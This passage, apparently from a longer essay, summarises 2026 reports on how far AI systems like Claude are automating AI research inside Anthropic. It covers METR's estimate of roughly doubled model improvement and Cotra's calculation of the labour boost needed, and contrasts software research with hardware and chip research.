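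Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July, grouped them into categories, and had Claude investigate how far AI was involved in each. A separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation. By this estimate, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means it did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude collaborated on or led over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

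Claude was judging its own contribution, so the 26% may be unreliable. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If AI led a quarter of the work and finished that part instantly, while the rest took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only 1.33 times as fast.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. It estimates that the company's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

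The figures are uncertain. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. The benchmark tasks have clear answers, unlike much real work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the parts removed. Even so, the assessment is better evidence of an accelerating contribution than anything in the history of chips.

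The evidence also suggests how much extra work such an acceleration requires. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, does the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Part of the improvement in AI models comes from using more computing to train them. If that part grows no faster than before, research on algorithms has to go two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup:

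2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times as much labor

Ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra settles on a boost of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold boost from its internal models, which is surprisingly close, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Doubling the pace of AI progress may require a tenfold increase in effective labor, even though AI experiments are programs that run on chips. Chip research would probably need a larger increase to double its pace, since many of its experiments use wafers.

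These figures mainly concern software research, which the definition of hardware progress excludes. Agents write code, start training runs and analyze the results entirely on computers. In one test cited in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper about a new gate insulator would require a deposition machine and wafers, and no comparable figures exist for that kind of work. Even in chip design, which is done on computers, agents still do badly on complete chips.

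Faster software research can still affect hardware by producing AI systems that are better at research, which chipmakers could then use. It also makes AI companies more dependent on chips. OpenAI says that computing power already limits its research, and expects this limit to matter more as AI removes others.
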